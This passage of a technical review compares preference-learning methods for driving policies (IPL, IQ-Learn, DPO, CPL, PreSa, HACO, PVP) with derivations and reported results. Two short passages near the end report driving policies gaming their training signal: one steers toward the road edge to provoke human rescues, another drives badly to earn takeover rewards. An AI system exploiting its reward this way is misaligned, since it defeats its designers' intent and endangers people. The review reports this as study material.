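| Lifting, mixed operators | 500 | 86.8 ± 2.8 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Can, skilled operators | 100 | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
| Can, mixed operators | 500 | 56.3 ± 8.8 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |

IPL scored higher than the explicit model on only two of the eight tasks. Hejna and Sadigh describe it as equal or better on six, but that count includes near-ties. On the other two, IPL scored clearly lower, by 28 points on one Hopper task and 9 on one Walker task. Averaged over the eight tasks, IPL scored 79.2, the explicit model 83.7 and the true reward 81.5. IPL scored higher than the true reward on six tasks, by less than 1.5 points each time, but offline scores can be high even when the reward is poor.

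The paper's stronger argument for IPL is its consistency. The standard deviation across training runs averaged 4.8 for IPL, 8.2 for the explicit model and 11.0 for the true reward. Nearly all of the gap between the first two comes from a single Hopper task, where the explicit model's deviation was 35. Without that task, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the explicit model. Avoiding one very unstable result is still useful, but these figures don't show that IPL is steadier in general.

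Tuning mattered at least as much as the choice between the two approaches. On the first Hopper task, an earlier research group reported a score of 11.6 for an explicit reward model. Hejna and Sadigh got 70.2 from the same kind of model after tuning it carefully and training on random sub-sections of each segment.

Removing the regulariser lowered scores far more than any other change. The score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on Hopper, from 59.9 to 4.9 on Walker, from 87.2 to 52.6 on lifting and from 57.6 to 13.8 on the can task. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to implied rewards that keep growing until the Q-values explode. On one task they examined more closely, moderate changes in λ had little effect. But they used a λ of 0.5 for the legged robots and 4 for the arm.

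IPL also needs fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the networks. It had 278,537, compared with 348,426 for the explicit model and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer, a reward-learning method that IPL outscored on five of the eight tasks. When Hejna and Sadigh shrank both IPL and the explicit model to about 14,000 parameters, the explicit model fitted the data poorly and needed about 35,000 to match IPL. At normal size, IPL saves only 20% of the explicit model's parameters, which would matter mainly where the reward model is very large.

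Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with the explicit model at different numbers of labels on five tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A script used the true reward to label the pairs without error. IPL's score for pressing a button rose from 53.3 with 500 labels to 90.2 with 4,000, while the explicit model's rose from 66.0 to 78.3. Across the five tasks and four label counts, IPL had the higher average in 11 of 20 cases. With only 500 labels, the explicit model was ahead on three of the five tasks, which matters because a driving project would probably have few labels.

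Hejna and Sadigh name instability as IPL's core limitation. Each update to V changes the implied rewards, which in turn changes what the policy should do. IPL often scored best well before the end of training. For the MetaWorld results, Hejna and Sadigh used the highest point on the average learning curve. Finding that point requires a measure of success that the labels alone don't provide.

There appears to be no published test of IPL on driving. The IPL experiments use legged robots and robot arms that work alone, so the results don't show how well IPL would work with other road users or with crashes that rarely appear in the data. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a benchmark for learning from human feedback, could be used to test IPL on driving. It includes three scenarios from the driving simulator SMARTS, with 1,000 recorded trajectories from trained agents.

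### Learning driving from demonstrations with IQ-Learn

The closest evidence from driving concerns IQ-Learn, the forerunner of IPL that Garg and colleagues designed for demonstrations. It uses the same subtraction to get a reward from Q, but it has no comparisons to fit. Its objective is to maximise

average of φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′)) over the expert's steps − (1 − γ) × average of V over starting states,

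where φ is a function that limits the benefit of very large rewards. The first term raises the implied reward of what the expert did. V combines the Q-values of all actions in a state, so the second term holds down the actions that the expert didn't choose. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). With the Q-values of 2.0 and 1.5 from the earlier example, it would keep the gap 62% of the time.

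Earlier methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) train two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the other, the policy, learns to make them indistinguishable. IQ-Learn instead optimises a single Q-function or, when actions are continuous, a Q-function and a policy trained with it rather than against it. From one demonstration by a simulated humanoid robot, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL.

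In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He applied IQ-Learn to recordings by Waymo's autonomous cars. They extracted 264 cases of a human driver following an autonomous car and 1,376 of a human following another human, each at least 15 seconds long and without lane changes. The policy maps the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed to an acceleration. The table gives the normalised error in the simulated gap for drivers behind an autonomous car, whom Wen and colleagues grouped by driving style, and for human drivers in NGSIM, an older set of recordings.

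| Method | Non-aggressive drivers | Aggressive drivers | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.252 |
| GAIL | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.269 |
| Intelligent driver model (a traffic formula) | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.288 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.398 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.326 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

IQ-Learn had the lowest error in every column, but the test sets for the first two columns contain only about 18 and 22 events. Wen and colleagues also kept the version of each learned model that did best on the test set, so the learned models' reported errors are probably all too low. On NGSIM, which has 269 test events, IQ-Learn's error was 6% below GAIL's.

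They then used the recovered rewards to compare the gaps drivers prefer behind autonomous and human-driven cars. At 12 to 16 metres per second, the reward for non-aggressive drivers was highest at a gap of 22 to 28 metres behind an autonomous car and 14 to 20 metres behind a human-driven one. The average gap in the recordings was also larger behind autonomous cars, at 21.7 metres compared with 18.2, although these averages mix different speeds. The direction of the difference is therefore credible, but its size is less certain because the recovered rewards also reflect how the leading cars behaved.

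All of these methods fit a single reward to the whole group. In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) shows what can happen when the demonstrators have different goals. He trained three artificial experts for a simulated intersection: an egoistic one rewarded only for its own progress, an altruistic one rewarded only for its effect on other cars, and a prosocial one in between. He then trained IQ-Learn on an equal mixture of their demonstrations. The car chose between three target speeds, and the simulator handled the steering.

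With the standard penalty, which pulls the implied reward towards zero, the car reached its destination in only 24% of drives and spent half its time stopped. Koev then added a second penalty, which pulls the reward towards a hand-written target for one of the three characters, and used the same demonstrations every time.

| Target of the added penalty | Collisions | Arrivals | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
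| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Egoistic | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic | 11% | 1% | 88% |

Changing the penalty moved the arrival rate from 1% to 55%. Part of this effect arises because the target contains a written reward. The target is also unusual in that, for reasons of scale, Koev pulled the reward for each step towards the return for the rest of the drive. The artificial experts were also poor drivers. They crashed in 25% to 29% of drives, and the written reward for individual progress had a collision penalty only twice as large as its bonus for arriving. Still, the demonstrations did not determine how the car should drive, and the penalty decided much of what they left open. IPL could face the same problem if its labels came from several experts with different preferences, because it also fits one reward to all of their labels and relies on a penalty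 to choose among the rewards that fit.

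## How can a policy be trained directly on comparisons?

IPL needs no reward network, but it still trains a Q-function and a value function before producing a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, which choose an answer to a prompt. The same mathematics applies to a planner that chooses a trajectory for a traffic situation.

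### Deriving the DPO loss

Let x be what the car observes and y a trajectory it could plan. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen policy, usually the result of imitation learning. DPO starts from the goal of maximising reward while staying close to that policy:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over trajectories sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference policy.

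The best policy for this goal has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward,

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and put the result into the goal. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). No policy can change the first part, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

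Computing Z(x) would require the reward of every possible trajectory. Comparisons avoid this, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both trajectories if they start from the same situation. The difference is therefore

margin = β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)),

and the loss is −log of 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). The implicit reward of a trajectory is β log(π/π_ref), so training the policy on this loss also fits a reward.

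Suppose β is 0.1 and the labeller prefers waiting for a gap behind the lorry to squeezing out.

| | Reference probability | New probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.1 × log 1.5 = 0.041 |
| Squeezing out (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069 |

The margin is 0.11. The planner now waits three times as often as it squeezes out, but the model gives the label a probability of only 0.53, up from 0.50 before training. A probability of 0.82 would require a margin of 1.5, and waiting would have to become about 3.3 million times as probable as squeezing out. With β = 1, a factor of 4.5 would be enough. A small β therefore lets the policy move very far from the reference.

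When all the labels for a pair agree, the loss doesn't limit the margin between the two trajectories, as is also true with an explicit reward model. The loss keeps falling as the rejected trajectory's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. With an explicit model, however, the designer can still limit how far the policy moves in the later reinforcement learning stage.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one. Unexpected labels have more weight, as they do when training a neural reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a language model's output could degenerate.

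The DPO paper's tests covered only text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning 58% of the time.

### Whole trajectories and single steps

DPO suits a planner that outputs a whole trajectory at once. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same observation, so Z(x) cancels exactly. The planner also makes only one choice, so there are no later choices to evaluate. Yang and colleagues write the DPO loss for planners in this form, with the imitation-trained policy as the reference. The planner must assign a probability to each trajectory, which is easy if it picks from a fixed list and harder if it outputs a single path.

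A real car usually follows only the start of a plan before it replans. DPO nevertheless treats the trajectory as if the car would follow it to the end, so a label may depend on a final second that the car never drives.

A policy that chooses acceleration and steering at each step needs a different interpretation. The probability of a segment is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how traffic responds. Traffic responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so those terms cancel, and the log-ratio for a segment is the sum of the log-ratios for its actions. But an action also affects everything that follows, so the best policy weights it by its Q-value instead of its immediate reward:

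β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage of the action, with Q* and V* taken under the best policy for the penalised goal. Ignoring discounting and chance, the advantages over a segment add up to

total reward + V*(last state) − V*(first state).

If two segments start in the same state, the value of that state cancels, but the values of their last states generally don't. Fitting a step-by-step policy to labels in this way therefore assumes that labellers care about where the car ends up as well as the rewards within the segment.

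### Do people judge reward or regret?

The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), or how much worse the action is than the best one. In the lorry example, the best policy is to pull out immediately, which has a value of 240. Waiting one more second and then pulling out is worth 15 + 0.9 × 240 = 231, so waiting has a regret of 9 and pulling out has none. A one-second clip of either action earns a reward of 15, so labellers who judge summed reward should choose between the clips at random, while those who judge regret should nearly always prefer pulling out.

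*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes regret as a model of human preferences and illustrates it with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before the crash is penalized, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape. But the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

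To test the model, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online, using a grid world in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount with each move. The regret model predicted held-out answers with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

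The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the other model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. This is fair evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, but Knox and colleagues had taught the participants the dollar value of every event, which nobody can do for a driving expert.

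Unlike comparisons of summed reward, comparisons of regret would also reveal the constant shift in rewards that can make a crash look better than carrying on. Such a shift changes which actions are best, so it changes their regret and the labels people are likely to give. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited labels covering every pair of segments, the regret model identifies the set of optimal policies. They also gave examples in which the summed-reward model does not.

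The model assumes that labellers recognise the best action and judge the decision rather than its outcome. Overtaking on a blind bend has high regret even if no traffic is coming, but a labeller who sees a clip in which nothing goes wrong may approve of the manoeuvre. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions, so a driving project would have to tell its labellers which to judge.

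### Contrastive preference learning

Using regret with an explicit reward is expensive, because every change to the reward changes the best policy and therefore every regret. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoids the calculation. It assumes that the expert's best policy maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, with a weight of α. For such a policy,

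advantage of a in s = α log π*(a|s).

The sum of advantages is the negative of regret, so each segment gets the score

sum over the steps of γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ),

and the loss is again −log of the Bradley–Terry probability, now computed from the difference in scores. Suppose the policy gives the three actions in segment A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and those in segment B 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The products are 0.15 and 0.024. With α = 1 and no discounting, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.024), or 86%. Training only has to adjust these action probabilities.

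CPL doesn't need the penalty that IPL uses to stop rewards from drifting upwards. The policy network cannot add a constant to every log-probability in a state, because the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. DPO corresponds to a version of CPL with a reference policy, in which each segment is a single action and both actions are taken in the same state.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the expert's optimal policy from unlimited labels if people's labels follow the regret model. They also prove that, with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward. The second result is weak, because even a dangerous policy π is optimal for the reward α log π, as long as it gives every action some probability.

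In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm learned six tasks from synthetic labels. Given one comparison for every two segments, CPL outperformed an explicit reward model on five tasks when the policy observed the robot's state, and the two performed about equally when it observed images. With images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for the explicit model. The labels came from the regret model that CPL assumes, although Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help the explicit model too.

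They also used human labels for four of the datasets Hejna and Sadigh had tested IPL on, and again included Preference Transformer, the larger reward-learning method.

| Task and source of recordings | Labels | Explicit reward model | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, throughout training | 500 | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |
| Hopper, end of training | 100 | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
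| Walker, throughout training | 500 | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Walker, end of training | 100 | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |

CPL beat the simpler explicit model on three of the four tasks but did much worse on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for that task fit the regret model poorly because one person produced them all by following rules planned in advance. Preference Transformer had the highest average, at 88.1 compared with 84.8 for CPL. Because there were so few labels, CPL also needed an extra model that learned to predict the labeller's choices and then labelled many more pairs, which made the method less simple.

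### PreSa and the driving test with human feedback

A driver may prefer an unsafe clip because it is faster. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), in which labellers choose which of two segments completes the task better and, in a separate session, judge whether each segment is safe.

PreSa uses a version of CPL that measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy. For the safety labels, it gives each segment a score

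ψ = sum over the steps of γᵗ β log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ))

and subtracts the average score of all segments, z. The modelled probability that a segment is safe is 1 / (1 + exp(−(ψ − z))). If ψ is 2.0 and z is 0.5, this is 82%. The full objective is to

minimise the CPL loss, subject to: average probability of the correct safety label ≥ δ.

During training, an adjustable weight on the safety term rises while the average is below δ. This makes safe segments more probable under the policy and unsafe ones less probable. The constraint applies only to the average, so a δ of 0.95 still allows the policy to get some segments badly wrong.

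Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on an intersection and a U-turn in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The car had to reach its goal quickly without hitting other vehicles. People labelled pairs of recorded segments and later judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each drive. The two baselines were CPL, trained on a single overall preference for each pair, and Safe RLHF, which fits explicit reward and cost models and then trains a policy on them. Task completion is reported relative to PreSa.

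| Method | Intersection: safe drives | Intersection: task completion | U-turn: safe drives | U-turn: task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| CPL, overall preferences | 80% | 0.95 | 73% | 0.87 |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 0.92 | 55% | 0.82 |

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small test. Gong and colleagues judged ten drives from each of three training runs, so PreSa and CPL differed by about two drives at the intersection and three at the U-turn. The best policy was still unsafe in more than one drive in eight. PreSa also had more information, with a preference and two safety labels for each pair instead of one preference, so the test doesn't show that separating the judgements caused the improvement. The paper doesn't give the number of human labels, so we can't estimate how much labelling the method requires.

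The larger driving test used a formula to label 10,000 pairs for each of nine tasks in MetaDrive, another simulator. PreSa's average safety cost was 0.51, where 1 is the permitted limit, and it stayed under the limit on all nine tasks. Safe RLHF's average cost was 1.25, and its reward was slightly higher than PreSa's, at 0.37 compared with 0.32. A method with access to the true rewards and costs reached a reward of 0.42 but exceeded the limit on two tasks.

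Comparisons between unsafe segments were useful. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, the average reward across eight tasks with simulated robots and vehicles fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77.

They also give a mathematical bound and interpret it as showing that a policy that does well on the safety labels will remain safe when deployed. The bound covers new segments from the same source as the training data, but not the situations that the new policy creates by driving differently, which are the usual cause of problems in imitation learning.

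### What each method recovers

| Method | What the labels are assumed to reflect | What training produces | What it can score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | Summed reward | A reward, then a policy | Any state and action |
| IPL | Summed reward | A Q-function, then a policy | Any state and action, given what happens next |
| DPO | Reward of a whole trajectory | A policy | Trajectories from the same situation |
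| CPL | Regret | A policy | Actions in the same state |
| PreSa | Regret, plus separate safety labels | A policy | Actions in the same state, relative to the reference |

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward, except for an added amount that depends only on the situation. That amount affects neither the labels nor the best policy, so the policy can choose trajectories without it. But DPO's implicit reward can't be used to tell whether one junction is more dangerous than another, because the missing amount may differ between them.

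CPL learns advantages, which include the consequences of each action, so they become inaccurate on a wet road, as IPL's Q-values do. With an explicit reward model, engineers could rerun reinforcement learning in a wet-road simulator without collecting new labels.

### Falling probabilities and the reference policy

The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two trajectories compare, not on where the rest of the probability goes. In the example, waiting rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and squeezing out fell to 0.10. If they had instead fallen to 0.03 and 0.01, the margin would still be 0.11 and the loss would not change. The preferred trajectory would have lost most of its probability, and 96% of the probability would be on trajectories that this label doesn't cover, possibly including crashes. Hejna and colleagues show that CPL has the same problem when data is limited, because many policies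 can share the lowest loss, including some that favour actions nobody recorded.

Continuous actions make this easier to see. PreSa follows CPL's implementation in measuring the log-probability of an action by the negative squared distance from the policy's output. Suppose a labeller prefers steering straight ahead to steering 1 degree right. If the policy steers a degrees to the right, the difference in log-probability is

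−a² + (a − 1)² = 1 − 2a.

This is 1 when the policy steers straight and 7 when it steers 3 degrees left, so the loss is lower for swerving left than for the action the labeller preferred. Other pairs can correct this, but only if some of them show a car steering too far left.

Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that low probabilities for both segments raise the loss. In the steering example with λ = 0.5, the best output becomes 1 degree left, which still overshoots, but no longer without limit. Another remedy is to keep an imitation term in the loss. Yang and colleagues describe a driving method that adds one to DPO.

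Because DPO measures improvement over the reference policy, a label can look well fitted while the planner is still more likely to choose the rejected trajectory. Suppose the reference gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.40. If training moves these to 0.02 and 0.27, the margin is 0.11, as in the first example, but the planner still chooses the rejected trajectory about 13 times as often as the preferred one. A manoeuvre with zero probability under the reference also stays at zero in the formula for π*, however high its reward.

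Results also depend on α, which sets how strongly the policy is tied to the reference. As Gong and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 0.8, PreSa's average cost on the eight robot and vehicle tasks was 0.81, 1.26, 2.12 and 1.35. Only the cost at α = 0.2 is within the safety limit, although they describe PreSa as robust to this setting.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the policy that generated the labelled samples as the reference policy. If it isn't available, they recommend training a reference policy to imitate the preferred samples. Driving clips may come from human drivers or an older planner, so the original policy is likely to be unavailable in many cases. Standard CPL has no reference policy, but Hejna and colleagues usually started it from a policy trained by imitation, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

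## Why does learning work when no reward signal is available?

Preference methods can train a driving policy without being given a score for any drive because labels record which outcomes people consider better, and unlabelled driving recordings show what each action leads to. A constraint also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the labels and recordings are most reliable.

In the lorry example, suppose labellers prefer clips of the free lane to clips of the car stuck behind the lorry. Those labels don't show how to reach the free lane, but recordings of cars pulling out do, even if they are unlabelled. A Q-function can learn from these recordings by passing the value of the free lane back to the action that led there. But it also gives values to actions that no recording contains, such as turning the wheel hard at 25 metres per second. Those values are guesses, and a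 policy that searches for the highest value will tend to find guesses that are too high, so the constraint keeps the policy away from such actions.

### Removing one source at a time

Without labels, an offline learner can do little except copy the actions in its data. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) shows this for an algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones, as IPL does when it extracts its policy. If every reward is zero, all actions get the same weight and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning.

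In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a car in MetaDrive from human takeovers, and it reached its destination in 86% of test drives. Part of the training passes values from each state to the one before, which gives the car information about the consequences of its actions. Without that part, success fell to 22%, though they trained that version only once. DPO and CPL have no such part, so they rely on the labellers to judge where a manoeuvre will lead.

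Removing the constraint can hurt performance even more. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained a car that succeeded in 81% of drives when it learned from comparisons plus a term for imitating the expert, but in only 4% when it learned from comparisons alone. The expert in this test was a neural network.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

The strongest objection to this account is that an offline learner can do well even when its reward is wrong, so a good score doesn't show that the labels taught the policy anything. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks, using five offline algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several sets of recordings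 of Hopper, the one-legged robot, policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than behaviour cloning and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer.

Learning works without a reward signal because offline algorithms are pessimistic. They cannot test what happens outside the recorded driving, so many of them treat it as the worst case. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the worst possible return is −10, and a pessimistic algorithm might assign this value to everything outside the recordings. The table compares a car that stays within the recorded driving forever with one that leaves it after five steps.

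| Reward at each step | Stays within the recordings | Leaves after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.9 |
| −0.5 (a true reward of 0.5, negated) | −5.0 | −8.0 |

Staying within the recordings is better in both rows, even though the reward in the second row penalises every step of good driving. If the recordings of bad driving stop early, because the robot fell or a supervisor stepped in, then staying within the recordings also means avoiding those mistakes. A learner that can experiment lacks this protection. If a crash ends the drive without a penalty, the learner will soon find that crashing immediately earns 0, which is better than −5.

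Li and colleagues call this incentive a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise the return under the given reward, subject to: never leave the recorded states and actions.

If every policy that meets the constraint performs well, the reward hardly matters. So the learner does well if either the reward is right or the data have this helpful bias, as long as the recordings cover what the best policy would do.

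Recorded driving probably has a strong bias of this kind, because people rarely crash and safety drivers take over before a test car does. But the bias is not always enough. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose recordings all last 1,000 steps however well it runs, training with wrong rewards usually did no better than copying the recorded behavior. It also tended to fail on recordings from a mixture of good and bad policies, where there are many ways to stay within the data. If a driving dataset contains both tailgating and safe following, a bias toward survival does not by itself determine which one the policy learns.

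Shin and colleagues found the same problem in an existing set of benchmarks, which includes two traffic tasks. They trained one algorithm separately with the true reward, with a constant equal to the average reward, and with zeros. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over three training runs, alongside those of a random policy.

| Task | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
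| Traffic on a ring road | −42.5 | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 |
| Traffic at a motorway merge | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Hopper, throughout training | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, mix of partly trained and expert policies | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 18.3 |

On the ring road, a constant reward did almost as well as the true one, so we can't judge a learned reward by its score there. At the merge, the reward mattered a great deal. Shin and colleagues then used the true reward to generate comparisons at the merge and fitted reward models to them. The resulting policies closed 84% to 110% of the gap between the random policy and the one trained on the true reward. These results are useful for traffic, but the merge task involves directing the flow of vehicles, which is a different problem from driving one car well.

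Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on the kinds of recordings described in the two Hopper rows, so it is only weak evidence of a good recovered reward that IPL came close to true-reward training on them. The choice of algorithm matters too. Li and colleagues found that training with wrong rewards generally did worse than training with the true one on the first kind of Hopper recording. They also found that IQL, the algorithm used in most of the IPL experiments, could sometimes succeed with wrong rewards.

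### What a fair test would control for

A fair test would train the same algorithm on the same recordings with zero, random and negated rewards, and report those scores beside the main result. Li and colleagues turn them into a measure of how much the data help:

bias = best achievable score / (best achievable score − lowest score from the three wrong rewards).

If the best achievable score is 100 and the lowest wrong-reward score is 80, the bias is 5. If the lowest is 10, the bias is 1.1, and a high score is much better evidence that the reward was right. When all three wrong rewards match the best score, the bias is infinite. For methods such as DPO, which have no reward to replace, a researcher could shuffle or reverse the preference labels instead.

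Some later work on preferences includes such checks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares true and wrong rewards on each dataset, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses robot-arm recordings from which a policy learns nothing useful when trained with random or constant rewards. A fair test would also avoid recordings in which the bad drives are always the short ones.

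An even better test is to teach opposite behaviours from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues did this with a pole hinged to a cart, using 1,000 random recordings of 200 steps each. While the cart was in view, the pole spun clockwise for an average of 71 steps per recording and anticlockwise for 72. Training on preferences for clockwise spinning raised the clockwise average to 128, and training on the opposite preferences raised the anticlockwise average to 190. No bias in the recordings can explain both results. Researchers could run a similar test for driving by asking one group of labellers to favour brisk driving and another to favour caution, then checking whether the two trained cars differ in the expected direction.

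### Takeovers as comparisons

The objection is weaker when the policy drives during training, because the training data then includes the consequences of its own actions. A person can keep this reasonably safe by watching and taking over when necessary. Each intervention also provides a comparison, since the person's action was presumably better than the one the policy was about to take.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that the parts of a drive without interventions are informative too, because the policy's actions there were probably good enough. Their method turns both interventions and the lack of them into constraints on a Q-function. In tests that included a real robot car, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

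Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), from Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trains a Q-function without any reward from the simulator. At each step of a takeover, it minimises

Q(s, rejected action) − Q(s, human action),

so the human's action gains value and the rejected one loses it. Ordinary Q-learning updates, with the reward left out, pass these values back to earlier states. The result is a proxy value, which ranks actions by what the human seems to want and has no natural unit such as metres travelled.

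This creates an incentive to provoke takeovers, because the human's actions have the highest values. To counter it, HACO adds a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two actions.

Each action is a vector with two components, steering and acceleration, and the penalty for a takeover depends on the directions of the policy's and the human's actions, not their size. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes, the penalty is 2. If both brake in a straight line, it is 0, even if the human brakes ten times as hard. When the researchers removed this penalty, the car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, where the human had always rescued it, and it never reached its destination in testing. When they used a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover instead, the car stayed parked. They suspect that a fixed penalty punishes correct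 actions because people often take over slightly late. They trained each of these two versions only once.

### Proxy value propagation

Proxy value propagation (PVP), the method that Peng and colleagues tested, gives the values fixed targets. At each takeover step, it minimises

(Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, rejected action) + 1)²,

and at every step, with or without a takeover, it also minimises

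(Q(s, a) − γ × highest Q in the next state)².

Suppose the car accelerates towards the lorry and the human brakes. Braking gets a target of 1 and accelerating gets −1. With γ = 0.9, the value of the action one step earlier moves towards 0.9 and the value of the action before that towards 0.81, although nobody labelled either action. The policy therefore learns to favour actions that lead to situations where it has learned what a human would do. A weakness of the formula is that the earlier action gets a value of 0.9 even if it caused the danger, because a good response was available in the next state.

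PVP can label the action the human rejected because it sets that action's Q-value directly and doesn't need the next state. Giving the human's actions a reward of 1 and the rejected ones a reward of −1 would not work, because Q-learning requires the state that follows each action, and the car never carried out the rejected one. Only the positive rewards are usable. Peng and colleagues tried training on those alone and found that the policy learned nothing useful, because driving badly until the human took over earned the most reward.

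Takeovers become rare as the car improves, so PVP draws half of every training batch from the steps under human control. Without this balancing, success in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. Adding the simulator's own written reward also lowered success, from 73% to 47% in CARLA and from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive. Peng and colleagues trained these altered versions only once, but the results suggest that the takeovers already contained most of the information the written reward could add.

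### Adding a cost for disturbing traffic

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps HACO's proxy values and takeover cost and adds a cost for disturbing the vehicles behind. A standard traffic formula predicts how the following cars' average speed will change if the car continues its current action, and the cost is meant to grow with that change. As printed, the cost formula gives a negative value when the following cars slow down, so it is safer to rely on the paper's verbal description.

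Huang and colleagues describe the method as reward-free, but an engineer wrote the disturbance cost and chose its weight. The cost reduced the rate of disturbances from 0.038 with HACO to 0.0023, though safety hardly changed. The simulated drivers following the car obeyed the same traffic formula that the cost uses to predict them, so real drivers would be harder to predict.

### Human time and collisions

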